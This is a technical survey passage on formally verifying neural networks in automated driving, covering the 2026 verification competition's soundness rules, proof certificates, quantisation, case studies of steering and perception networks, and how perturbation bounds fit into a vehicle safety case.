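The competition now uses this kind of test. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance of its SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so any reported proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five tools each reported that 14 could be proved. SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from random logical formulas, serves the same purpose because its designer knew all 100 answers in advance.

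### What the 2026 competition accepted as an answer

A tool that reports a counterexample must supply the input, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. In earlier years, they allowed the input and the output to violate the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changes the question, because a property can be true for the original set of inputs and false for a slightly larger one. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both count as correct.

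Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, on an ordinary processor. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they put the answer in a separate category. They give it full points but do not use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

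In the two-neuron network, the smallest margin at a radius of 0.14999 is 0.00002, so the network is robust. The input (0.45, 0.35) produces a tie but lies just outside the radius, so the organisers would reject it. The input (0.45001, 0.34999) is permitted and misses a tie by 0.00002. Under the new rule, it would still earn full points as a counterexample, as would a correct proof of robustness, but the false counterexample could no longer discredit the proof. Using the same software each time makes the verdict reproducible, though a different chip might still give another result this close to the boundary.

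The table shows how many incorrect results or missing counterexamples each tool had in the regular track, and where most of them occurred. The sentence classifiers belong to safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 instances.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers |
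| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no penalties. The penalties include counterexamples that were missing or failed the check, so they are not a count of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. Without its 94 penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 points and overtaken PyRAT for third place.

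A count of zero doesn't show that a tool's proofs are right, since the organisers can refute a proof only if someone has a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer states that these results are unsound, but the competition credited it with 204 proofs.

### Outward rounding, exact arithmetic and certificates

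Outward rounding keeps bounds valid by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three decimal places, a lower bound of 1/3 becomes 0.333 and an upper bound of 1/3 becomes 0.334. The interval widens a little with each operation but still contains the true value. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact arithmetic, provided that the verifier also accounts for rounding in the running network. The analysis depends on how that network computes its sums, so switching to Winograd convolution or a less precise chip can invalidate the analysis. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

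Exact arithmetic stores numbers as fractions and never rounds. Jia and Rinard doubt that exact MILP solvers would be fast enough for neural networks, and they point out that the verifier would have to compute l and u exactly too. Even then, the result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

A proof certificate lets a small, independent program check a result without relying on the solver. The two-neuron network at a radius of 0.13 needs a certificate with two cases because the solver has to split on h₂. Within this radius, x₁ lies between 0.47 and 0.73, and x₂ is at most 0.33.

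- If h₂ is on, a harmful input needs x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1.9. Adding x₁ ≤ 0.73 to three times x₂ ≤ 0.33 gives x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 1.72, which is a contradiction.
- If h₂ is off, a harmful input needs x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1. But x₁ ≥ 0.47 and x₂ ≤ 0.33 give x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.14.

The certificate records the split and the multipliers, which are 1 and 3 in one case and 1 and 1 in the other. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, which it can do using fractions. It doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers, or whether it rounded, as long as they produce a contradiction. For a larger network, the certificate also has to justify every l and u.

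Certificates can become very large, because every subproblem at which the search ends needs its own multipliers. α,β-CROWN examined 7.2 million subproblems to prove the ACAS Xu properties without clipping, and at least half of these were end points. With just one multiplier for each of the 300 ReLUs, the certificates would contain about a billion numbers. The longest quadrotor proof, with about 1.5 billion subproblems, would have over 200 times as many end points. Better cutting planes and clipping reduce the number of subproblems, which also makes proofs easier to check.

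Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods work only with a particular verifier, so they cannot test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues call compulsory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition. In 2026, a tool that reported a counterexample had to supply the input, but a tool could report a proof without evidence.

A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, but it describes the network as written in the constraints. It may not apply if the vehicle runs a different version.

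### Quantising a network after verification

Developers often quantise a network for a vehicle's chip, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory and energy. This changes the weights, so a bound computed beforehand applies only to the original network. The quantised network's bound can be smaller or larger.

In the two-neuron network, the minimum adversarial distortion in the L-infinity norm is 0.15. The table shows how this value changes if the chip rounds only the constant 0.1 in the margin. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant decimal digits.

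| Storage of the constant | Stored value | Minimum adversarial distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.150 |
| Bfloat16 | about 0.1001 | just under 0.150 |
| Steps of 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.1375 |
| Steps of 1/4 | 0 | 0.200 |

A certificate for a radius of 0.14 would be false for the version with steps of 1/8. The engineer can still transfer a certificate if the original margin is larger than the reduction caused by rounding. Rounding the constant to 0.125 lowers every margin by 0.025. The original margin at a radius of 0.13 is at least 0.04, so that certificate remains valid, but the smallest margin at 0.14 is 0.02, which is too small to absorb the reduction.

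For a real network, the engineer needs a bound on the difference between the two versions over all permitted inputs. The solver can compute this bound from a program that contains both versions, much as it uses two copies of a network to compute the maximum resilience. The competition's new specification format can express this comparison.

Verifying the quantised network directly avoids the transfer. Jia and Rinard describe a design that also removes the dependence on hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact sum is a multiple of s₀·s₁. Rounding the chip's result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum as long as the chip's error is less than half of s₀·s₁. If s₀ and s₁ are both 1/128, the error has to stay below about 0.00003. Every chip that meets this limit computes the same scores, whatever the order of addition.

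A MIP can represent the rounding exactly. If a chip rounds z to the nearest multiple of s, the output is s·k, where k is an integer and s·k differs from z by at most s/2. Encoding the rounding this way adds an integer variable for each rounded neuron, even one whose ReLU is stable, so the program becomes harder to solve.

Networks whose weights are all −1 or 1 are the extreme case of quantisation, and Jia and Rinard cite exact verifiers for them. Two of the three traffic sign networks in the competition still have some real-valued parameters, 832 in one and 2,368 in the other. Their designers added batch normalisation between the binary layers, so rounding errors can still occur there.

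## Experiments on driving networks

In 2017, Cheng and colleagues computed the maximum resilience of neural networks for two games. Only DeepTraffic involved driving, in a very simplified form. The other game was about eating apples and avoiding poison.

Later studies examine more realistic driving systems. Chih-Hong Cheng, the first author of the resilience paper, co-authored three that use a MIP. They cover a highway motion predictor, a lane departure warning system and a camera network from Audi. More recent studies of camera networks mostly use bound propagation. Only the lane departure study computes the smallest harmful perturbation, while most of the others prove that an output stays within a safe range.

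### A motion predictor for the highway

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) verified a network that suggests how a car should move on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration, expressed as a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves).

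When a vehicle is on the left, the predictor must never suggest a large velocity to the left. Cheng and colleagues expressed this as a limit on the mean of the distribution. After checking that the training data contained no such risky manoeuvres, they encoded the network as in the resilience paper. The solver then searched for the highest leftward velocity the network could suggest with a vehicle on the left. The program needs only one copy of the network because it does not compare an input with a perturbed version. The runs used a 12-core cloud machine.

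| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Highest velocity to the left, in m/s | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 549.1 |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28.2 |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 645.9 |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 13,351.2 |
| 4 × 60 | no maximum found | timeout |
| 4 × 60 | proved never to exceed 3 | 11,059.8 |

These networks were all trained on the same data, but their worst cases differ by a factor of more than four, from 0.47 m/s to 2.11 m/s. A car would take over seven seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide at the lower speed and less than two seconds at the higher speed.

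Cheng and colleagues report that not all the networks satisfied the safety property, but they do not give the limit on sideways speed that they applied. Only the two smallest networks would pass with a limit of 1 m/s, while all six would pass with 3 m/s, the limit they used for the largest. A car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a lane in 1.2 seconds, so the proof for the largest network rules out only an extreme manoeuvre.

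The solver could not find the maximum for that network, which has 240 hidden neurons, but it proved the fixed limit in about three hours. Network size again predicted solving time poorly, as the network with 20 neurons per layer took almost 20 times as long as the one with 25.

A limit on the mean can also allow a dangerous suggestion, because a mixture that gives equal weight to 3 m/s to the left and 3 m/s to the right has a mean of zero. A stricter limit, on the mean of each bell curve separately, would close this gap. The proof also assumes that the 84 inputs are correct. If the perception system fails to detect the vehicle on the left, the property does not apply.

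### A lane departure warning built on a transformer

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, computed the minimum adversarial distortion of a network that warns when a car is about to leave its lane. The network receives 14 features, including the distance to the lane centre, velocities, accelerations and the time to collision with surrounding vehicles, at each of ten time steps covering one second. It predicts whether the car will leave its lane within the next second and, if so, on which side and when. The data come from real traffic on German highways, recorded by a drone rather than by sensors in a car.

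Attention presents two obstacles, the softmax and the products of variables. Liao and colleagues removed the first by replacing softmax with Sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For example, the scores 0.5 and 0 become the weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the scores 1.5 and 0 become 1 and 0. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so binary variables can represent it exactly. Some of these variables encode the order of the scores, and others mark which scores get a positive weight.

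The products remain, so the result is a mixed integer program with quadratic constraints, like the one for arctangent networks. Liao and colleagues also used a layer normalisation that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the spread. These changes did not reduce accuracy. The Sparsemax transformer predicted the direction correctly in 98.3% of cases, compared with 98.0% for a softmax transformer with the same normalisation.

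The program was large for such a small network. Even with changes allowed only in the last time step, it had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. Two heuristics made it faster to solve with Gurobi.

One heuristic bounds the attention weights. A weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower bound and all the other scores are at their upper bounds, and largest in the opposite case. The resulting ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the full range from 0 to 1.

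The other heuristic searches outwards in steps. For example, the solver first considers only changes with an L1 norm of up to 0.01, then those between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. As with queries about a fixed radius, the early steps are the easiest, and the steps already cleared give a lower bound if time runs out. The solver can stop at the first step that contains a harmful change, since the smallest one must be there.

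The table shows the times for five inputs, with a limit of about an hour each.

| Version | Average time in seconds | Slowest input in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither heuristic | 2,367 | 3,603 |
| Bounds on the attention weights | 950 | 2,937 |
| Steps of 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 |
| Steps of 0.01 | 794 | 1,557 |
| Both, with steps of 0.005 | 297 | 1,413 |
| Both, with steps of 0.01 | 223 | 644 |

Searching in steps accounts for most of the gain. With steps of 0.005, adding the bounds slowed the solver slightly. Five inputs are too few to determine which step size is best.

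Liao and colleagues then compared the transformer with a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network of similar size that has fully connected layers in place of attention. An ordinary MILP was enough for the perceptron. The transformer was slightly more accurate, at 98.3% against 97.5%. Of 60 inputs that both networks classified correctly, the transformer tolerated the larger change on 26 and the perceptron on 32, with two ties, a difference that chance could easily produce.

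Their second comparison gives stronger evidence. They trained five networks of each kind and tested each on 20 inputs, with a threshold of 0.01 in the L1 norm. The perceptrons passed all 100 tests, but the transformers passed only 69. In the 31 failed tests, the smallest harmful change averaged 0.0041. The transformers were more accurate, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the less robust design.

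This finding covers only Sparsemax transformers with roughly 1,600 neurons, trained on one data set, and only errors in a single time step of a tenth of a second. A faulty sensor would probably give wrong readings for longer than that.

### A camera network from Audi

A network that takes camera images as input raises two further problems. It can have millions of neurons, and a condition such as "the road bends to the right" cannot be written as a formula over pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues addressed both problems in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) for a network that Audi had developed. The network uses a camera image to compute the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow, and serves as a backup for another system.

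They cut the network at a layer near the output. To express the input condition, they trained a small classifier that takes the neuron values at the cut and predicts whether the road in the image bends to the right. The MILP contains only this classifier and the layers after the cut, and leaves out the earlier layers, which do most of the image processing. The solver searches for neuron values at the cut for which the classifier predicts a right bend and the network steers far to the left.

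The answer depends on which neuron values the program allows. If it allows every value an image could produce, the solver always finds a violation, but the corresponding images look nothing like a road. Cheng and colleagues therefore restricted each neuron to the range of values it took on the training images, for example −0.1 to 0.6. These images came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany.

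These ranges were often still too wide, because they allowed combinations of neuron values that never occur on the road. For example, suppose two neighbouring neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. Separate ranges would still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. In some cases, Cheng and colleagues therefore also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons.

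With these restrictions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead, and they suspect the cause is the network itself. Driving straight through a bend also takes a car off the road, and it seems a more likely mistake than turning sharply the wrong way.

The proof holds only while the neuron values stay within the recorded ranges. The vehicle therefore has to monitor these values, raise a warning when one falls outside its range, and have a safe way to respond.

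The classifier also has to recognise every right bend, because the proof does not cover the ones it misses. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. This figure can be misleading. If 2% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses half of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee appears to hold with 99% probability, yet the proof covers only half the bends. The share of right bends that the classifier misses would be a better measure.

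Cheng and colleagues found no useful classifier for some conditions. Their classifier for detecting vehicles in adjacent lanes from the neurons near the output did little better than chance. They suggest that the network had already discarded this information because its output did not depend on it. If so, some other part of the automated vehicle has to account for traffic in adjacent lanes.

Audi's network is closer to one in a real vehicle than the others in these studies, since a carmaker developed it and the images come from a real road. But the result does not bound how much an image can change, because the solver would also need valid bounds for all the layers before the cut.

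### Steering from generated images

Another way to describe road scenes is to generate them from a few variables. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for networks that steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image from 5,120 values (80 by 64 grey pixels) to eight, and a decoder reconstructs the image from those eight.

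They attached the decoder to the steering network and used α,β-CROWN to verify the combined network, which takes the eight numbers as input. One of the five properties they checked requires the network to steer right everywhere in the region that represents right turns. Another requires the steering value to stay between 0.2 and 0.5 in the matching region. α,β-CROWN proved all five properties in less than a second each for both networks they tested, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18. The decoder ends in a sigmoid, which bound propagation can handle. A MILP cannot represent the sigmoid or the arctangent exactly.

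The proof covers only images the decoder can produce from these regions. Parameshwaran and Wang built each region around compressed images within two standard deviations of the average, then enlarged it slightly, so unusual views of the road may lie outside the regions.

One formula in the paper assigns an image to the right-turn group if the steering network turns right. If the experiments followed this formula, the group would exclude right bends where the network wrongly steers left, and the test could miss the errors it is meant to find. Grouping images by the action recorded from the simulator's autopilot would avoid this.

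### Fog, night and low sun between the tested strengths

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) asked whether a steering network that works in clear weather and in fog also works in all conditions in between. Their simulated car in CARLA drives at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controls only the steering. They trained two networks for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. One network in each pair was trained only on clear conditions, and the other was also trained on fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs each.

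At each position along the road, they rendered the same view in clear weather and, for example, in fog. They then blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The whole image now depends on one variable, the strength s. They divided its range into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the steering output on each piece. Their method doesn't use a MIP solver or split on individual neurons. α-CROWN took much longer and, because the pieces were already narrow, gave almost the same bounds.

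To decide how much steering error is too much, they started from the room the car has in its lane, 0.668 metres on each side. A constant steering error of Δδ, in radians, moves the car sideways by about

v²T²Δδ/(2L)

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up all the room. They chose this T to match the highway laps on which the car began to leave its lane, then used the same value for the arterial road.

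The verifier bounds how far the network's steering can deviate from its steering in clear weather, at positions roughly 14 metres apart. Ghalan and colleagues certify a network if the average deviation over the route cannot exceed 0.84 degrees, even when the strength changes from one position to the next. The table compares the certificates with simulator laps at full strength.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
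|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained on all | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, trained on clear | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, trained on all | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

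The two methods agreed in ten of twelve cases, and the car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases. On the arterial road in low sun, its largest deviation from the lane centre was 2.19 feet (0.668 metres), the most it could deviate without leaving the lane.

Ghalan and colleagues found actual patterns of fog and darkness, varying along the road, that raised the average error to about 1.2 times the limit, so the two disagreements do not come from loose bounds. No single strength applied to the whole road raised the error that far.

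They emphasise that one calculation covers all 10¹³³ combinations of ten possible strengths at each of 133 positions on the arterial road, more than anyone could drive or sample. But the worst of these combinations can be found by running the network only 1,330 times, because the average is largest when each position has its own worst strength. The proof is still useful because it also covers all the strengths between those ten.

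Averaging over the whole route is a more serious weakness. Suppose the steering error is ten times the limit at five positions in a row, or about 70 metres of road. The car would leave its lane, but these positions would add only 0.38 times the limit to the average over 133 positions. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds of driving would fit their formula better, since the formula assumes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds.

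The results for the arterial network trained only on clear conditions point to the same weakness. At full strength, its average error was 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. The error was higher at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that a check at full strength alone would have cleared the network, and they attribute its failed laps to the intermediate strengths. But the car drove those laps at full strength and left the lane every time, even though the network's average error there was within the limit. The criterion therefore missed two failures in the conditions the car drove in, and the network failed certification because of its error at intermediate strengths, which nobody has yet tested by driving.

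It is also unclear how well a blended image represents an intermediate condition, since mixing a clear image with a night image does not produce a picture of dusk. Ghalan and colleagues had rejected a physical model of fog because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's fog, even though the images were similar. Blended images could have the same problem. To check, one could render fog at several densities and compare the network's steering on those images with its steering on the blends.

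The arterial road has tighter bends than the highway, with a minimum radius of 22 to 27 metres compared with 45 to 63. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks for the arterial road on all four conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test. A certificate for one road is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same car, speed and method.

### Driving benchmarks in the 2026 competition

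The annual verification competition included several tasks related to driving. The table gives the number of proofs and counterexamples for the three highest-ranked tools.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 and 36 | 0 and 22 | 0 and 1 |
| Simplified YOLO | 72 | 66 and 0 | 64 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| Camera distance | 21 | 8 and 12 | 8 and 12 | 8 and 11 |
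| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 and 16 | 32 and 17 | 32 and 17 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 39 | 11 and 28 | 11 and 28 | 11 and 28 |

All three tools rely mainly on bound propagation or similar methods. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck can also call a MIP solver, but Ladner and colleagues do not break the results down by method. For networks of this size, bound propagation probably produced most of the results.

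The three traffic sign networks recognise 43 kinds of German road signs with an accuracy of 82% to 96%. The permitted change per pixel ranges from 1 to 15, presumably in steps of brightness. No tool proved robustness, even for a change of 1, probably because of the activation function, which returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. When the input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the output of such a neuron can vary by 2, while the output of a ReLU can vary by only 0.01. A MIP can represent the jump exactly with a binary variable, but its relaxation still lets the output vary by 2.

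The simplified YOLO detector gave much better results, but the property being verified is weak. The network predicts 845 bounding boxes, five for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, and only one of them has to keep identifying the object. As Ladner and colleagues describe the property, that box does not have to be in the right place, although a car needs to know where an obstacle is to brake for it. SuperSimple proved only 8 of the 72 instances without splitting, so most of the leading tools' proofs probably needed a search.

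In the camera-distance benchmark, which uses the image generators mentioned earlier, a counterexample shows that the requested and estimated distances disagree, but the error could come from either the generator or the perception network. The generator may have drawn the vehicle too near or too far, in which case the estimate could be correct. An engineer would have to look at the image before attributing the error to the perception network.

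The competition report does not describe the adaptive cruise control benchmark because its developers had not supplied a description in time, but the results show how hard it is to judge answers close to the limit. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 50 instances, so in at least one of them one tool proved the property and another found a counterexample. Neither lost points, probably because of the new tolerance rule for counterexamples that narrowly miss the limit.

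CCTSDB-YOLO, named after a collection of Chinese traffic sign images, was easier, probably because only two inputs can vary. All three tools and the older NNV solved all 39 instances.

### Traffic rules and the paths of pedestrians

Verification can also check whether the outputs of several networks are consistent with each other. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes a test of two networks on real driving images. One network detects objects and the other selects the car's action. The test checks whether a perturbation can make their outputs break safety and common-sense rules that they satisfied before.

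Across five increasing perturbation sizes, the share of test images proved robust was 96.82%, 92.68%, 82.64%, 6.21% and 0%. The method computes relaxed bounds rather than exact ones, so the sudden drop from 82.64% to 6.21% may occur because the networks start to break the rules or because the bounds become too loose to prove that they don't. Attacking the unproven images would help to distinguish these explanations, and an exact method could settle the question if it finished in time.

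*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies randomised smoothing, which needs neither a MIP nor bound propagation, to models that predict where pedestrians will walk. For every smoothed predictor tested, it certifies a radius within which the prediction stays reliable.

A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or cross, so a predictor can return several possible paths. Zhang and colleagues therefore define robustness in two ways, for the best prediction and for all possible predictions. Robustness for the best prediction may be enough for a car that plans around only the most accurate path, but the car cannot know in advance which path that will be. A car that has to brake whenever any predicted path enters the road needs robustness for all predictions.

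## What a perturbation bound can add to a driving safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the vehicle brakes in time for obstacles in its lane", into smaller claims about the sensors, the network and the brakes. A perturbation bound supports the smaller claim that input errors up to a stated size do not change the network's decision.

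In their 2017 paper on maximum resilience, Cheng and colleagues proposed using the bound as a contract. If the sensor team keeps the total error below the bound, the network's decision does not change.

### A contract for two sensors

The two-sensor network from the first section can serve as an example, with purely illustrative numbers. The score for "continue" is max(0, x₁ − 10) + max(0, x₂ − 10), and the score for "brake" is always 6. At α = 10, the maximum resilience is 2.30 metres in the L1 norm. The contract then reads:

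- The errors of the two sensors add up to less than 2.30 metres.
- Wherever one score leads by at least 2.30 at the true distances, the network makes the same decision from the measured distances.

Two sensors with a maximum error of 1 metre each satisfy the contract. A cheap sensor with a maximum error of 1.7 metres and a better one with 0.5 metres also satisfy it. If rain raises both maximum errors to 1.5 metres, the total can reach 3 metres and the guarantee no longer holds.

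The vehicle has no access to the true distances, so it can't check whether they give a large enough lead, but the bound also applies to the measured distances. If these give a lead of at least 2.30, the true distances, which are less than 2.30 metres away from them, must lead to the same decision. The vehicle can therefore act on any decision with a measured lead of 2.30 or more, and brake otherwise. With readings of 14 and 15 metres, the lead is 3 and the vehicle continues. With readings of 13.5 and 14 metres, the lead is 1.5, so the vehicle brakes even though the network's decision is "continue".

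This use of the bound requires k = 1, so the k = 2 values that Cheng and colleagues published could not serve in such a contract.

Few sensors have a hard limit on their error. Suppose the two errors are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The total then exceeds 2.30 metres in about one reading in 10,000, or once every 17 minutes at ten readings per second. Most of these breaches are harmless, because the network tolerates much larger errors on most readings. But the safety case has to include how often breaches occur, and real ones tend to come in long runs, such as when a sensor is dirty.

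### Choosing a network, retraining it and ruling out rare failures

The bound can also help a developer choose between networks whose scores are on a similar scale. If a second network is just as accurate and tolerates 3.4 metres at the same α, it can work with the sensors that err by 1.5 metres each in rain. The bound is useless without the accuracy figure, because a network that always brakes tolerates any error. Cheng and colleagues expect a network with a large bound to overfit little, but this is an intuition they did not test.

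The solver also returns the smallest harmful change it finds, and a developer can add inputs changed in this way to the training data once someone has decided on their correct labels. If an obstacle really is 2.30 metres closer, braking may be right, and training the network to ignore the difference would make it less safe.

Proof is most valuable where failures are too rare for testing to find. To show with 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one in a million inputs, an engineer needs about three million random tests without a failure. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, says in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that scenario tests work for common situations but are less reliable for rare ones, and that manufacturers may tune their vehicles to the scenarios they know. A certificate covers every input in the stated set, so a manufacturer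 cannot obtain one by tuning the network to only some of those inputs. Because formal verification takes a lot of computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety-critical and security-critical uses, and diagnostic methods that need less computation elsewhere.

### Rain, rotation and stickers

The most common objection to these bounds is that changes in road conditions do not resemble perturbations with a small norm. Dimming an image by 20% changes a white pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The certified CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition were trained for changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Shifting one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, the maximum, though a person would hardly notice.

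The objection applies to norms, but it does not rule out the method, because the solver can handle other sets of changes. Dimming, for example, needs only one variable, s. If x is the original image, the dimmed image is (1 − s)·x with s between 0 and 0.2. This is linear in s, so a MIP can represent it exactly. Ghalan and colleagues used one variable in a similar way for fog, night and low sun. The difficulty is then finding a formula that matches what the camera records. A formula for dimming doesn't describe glare, which saturates some pixels and hides part of the scene.

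Stickers need a different set of allowed perturbations from a norm ball. Suppose a sticker covers 5 by 4 pixels of a grey traffic sign image with 32 by 32 pixels. The sticker can change a pixel by 1, and an L-infinity radius of 1 permits every possible image. In the L1 norm, the total change can reach 20, and a radius that large would probably include images that fool the network, since altering two or three pixels was enough to fool the digit networks of Fischetti and Jo. An engineer can instead let only the 20 pixels under the sticker vary and repeat the query for each of the 812 positions. With so few free inputs, many neurons should stay stable. Stickers of other shapes, and signs seen from other distances, need further queries.

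Physical attacks have already worked on production vehicles. Kwiatkowska and Zhang report that some modern cars misread traffic signs, and show a sign on which someone had altered the digit 3. Unlike the attacker in a norm bound, a physical attacker can't set each pixel separately and needs a change that works from many distances and angles, but can make that change as large as they like. Yan and Yin list 50 classical attack methods and mark only two as physical, but they compiled the list to cover digital attacks, so the low count doesn't mean that physical attacks are rare. One of the two is expectation over transformation, which searches for a change that still works when the view varies.

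Some conditions, such as occlusion by a passing lorry, have no simple formula. Generative models can produce such scenes from a few variables, as in the steering experiments by Parameshwaran and Wang. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether these models are valid substitutes for the real environment. Physics-based models are easier to analyse, but they miss effects such as reflected rays in lidar, which measures distance with laser light. With either kind of model, the safety case needs separate evidence that the model covers the conditions on the road.

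### Stable decisions that are wrong

Robustness means that a decision stays the same, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a post stands 2 metres in front of the second sensor, while the first sensor sees 40 metres of free road. The scores are 30 for "continue" and 6 for "brake", so the network chooses "continue" and the car hits the post. This wrong decision is robust, because changing it would take a total error of 24 metres, more than ten times the bound in the contract.

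The solver can find this fault if the engineer checks a rule instead of a perturbation, such as the rule that the network must brake whenever either distance is below 10 metres. A MIP with one copy of the network finds a violation once the other distance reaches 16 metres. The proofs for ACAS Xu and the highway motion predictor also checked rules. Such rules are much harder to write down for camera images, as with the road bends in the Audi study.

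Yan and Yin relate adversarial examples to the safety of the intended functionality, the subject of the standard ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even though no component has broken. The car that drives into the post is an example, since the sensors and the network work as designed.

Proofs around test images can support claims about new scenes from the same distribution. If a verifier certifies 9,500 of 10,000 randomly drawn images, then with 95% confidence at least 94.6% of all images from that source are robust at the same radius. This estimate does not extend to another city or season, and consecutive video frames are too similar to count as independent draws. Maximum resilience needs no sample, but for images it can be far too pessimistic because it also covers inputs that are pure noise.

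### From a wrong output to a crash

A changed decision in a single frame does not necessarily cause an accident. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, processes ten images per second and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle first becomes visible at 60 metres, the car can still stop in time after the network misses it in 17 consecutive frames, during which the car covers 34 metres, but it hits the obstacle if the network misses it in 18.

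Small errors can also cause a crash without changing any class. Suppose the network estimates the distance, and the car brakes once the estimate is 30 metres or less. If the network overestimates by up to e metres, the true distance in the last frame before braking is more than 30 − e. The car moves another 2 metres before the next frame, so it starts braking with more than 28 − e metres left. It needs 25 metres to stop, so e must not exceed 3 metres.

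This limit is a simple perception contract, which specifies the outputs the perception system may produce for each true state of the vehicle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) sets two conditions for such a contract. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whenever the outputs satisfy the contract, which the calculation above shows for e = 3. Conformance means that the real perception system does satisfy it. Unlike a perturbation bound, which is based on what the network tolerates, a perception contract is based on the vehicle's safety requirements.

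An exact verifier could prove conformance for a small network with a few physical inputs. For camera systems, researchers usually check it on data. Miao and colleagues studied adaptive cruise control in simulated rain, fog and other conditions. The system used two large networks, YOLO to detect vehicles and LaneNet to find the lane. The team trained another network to infer which true states could have produced each output, and the controller assumes the riskiest of these states. In the example with e = 3, an estimate of 32 metres could mean a true distance of 29, so the controller would assume 29 and brake.

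They tested this on 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated the safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%) and made the corrected runs only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to violations of conformance, meaning the true state lay outside the inferred set. The controller can only guard against states in that set, so the argument would benefit most from a proof of conformance, which exact methods cannot yet supply for networks of this size.

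### Bounds on perception error from data

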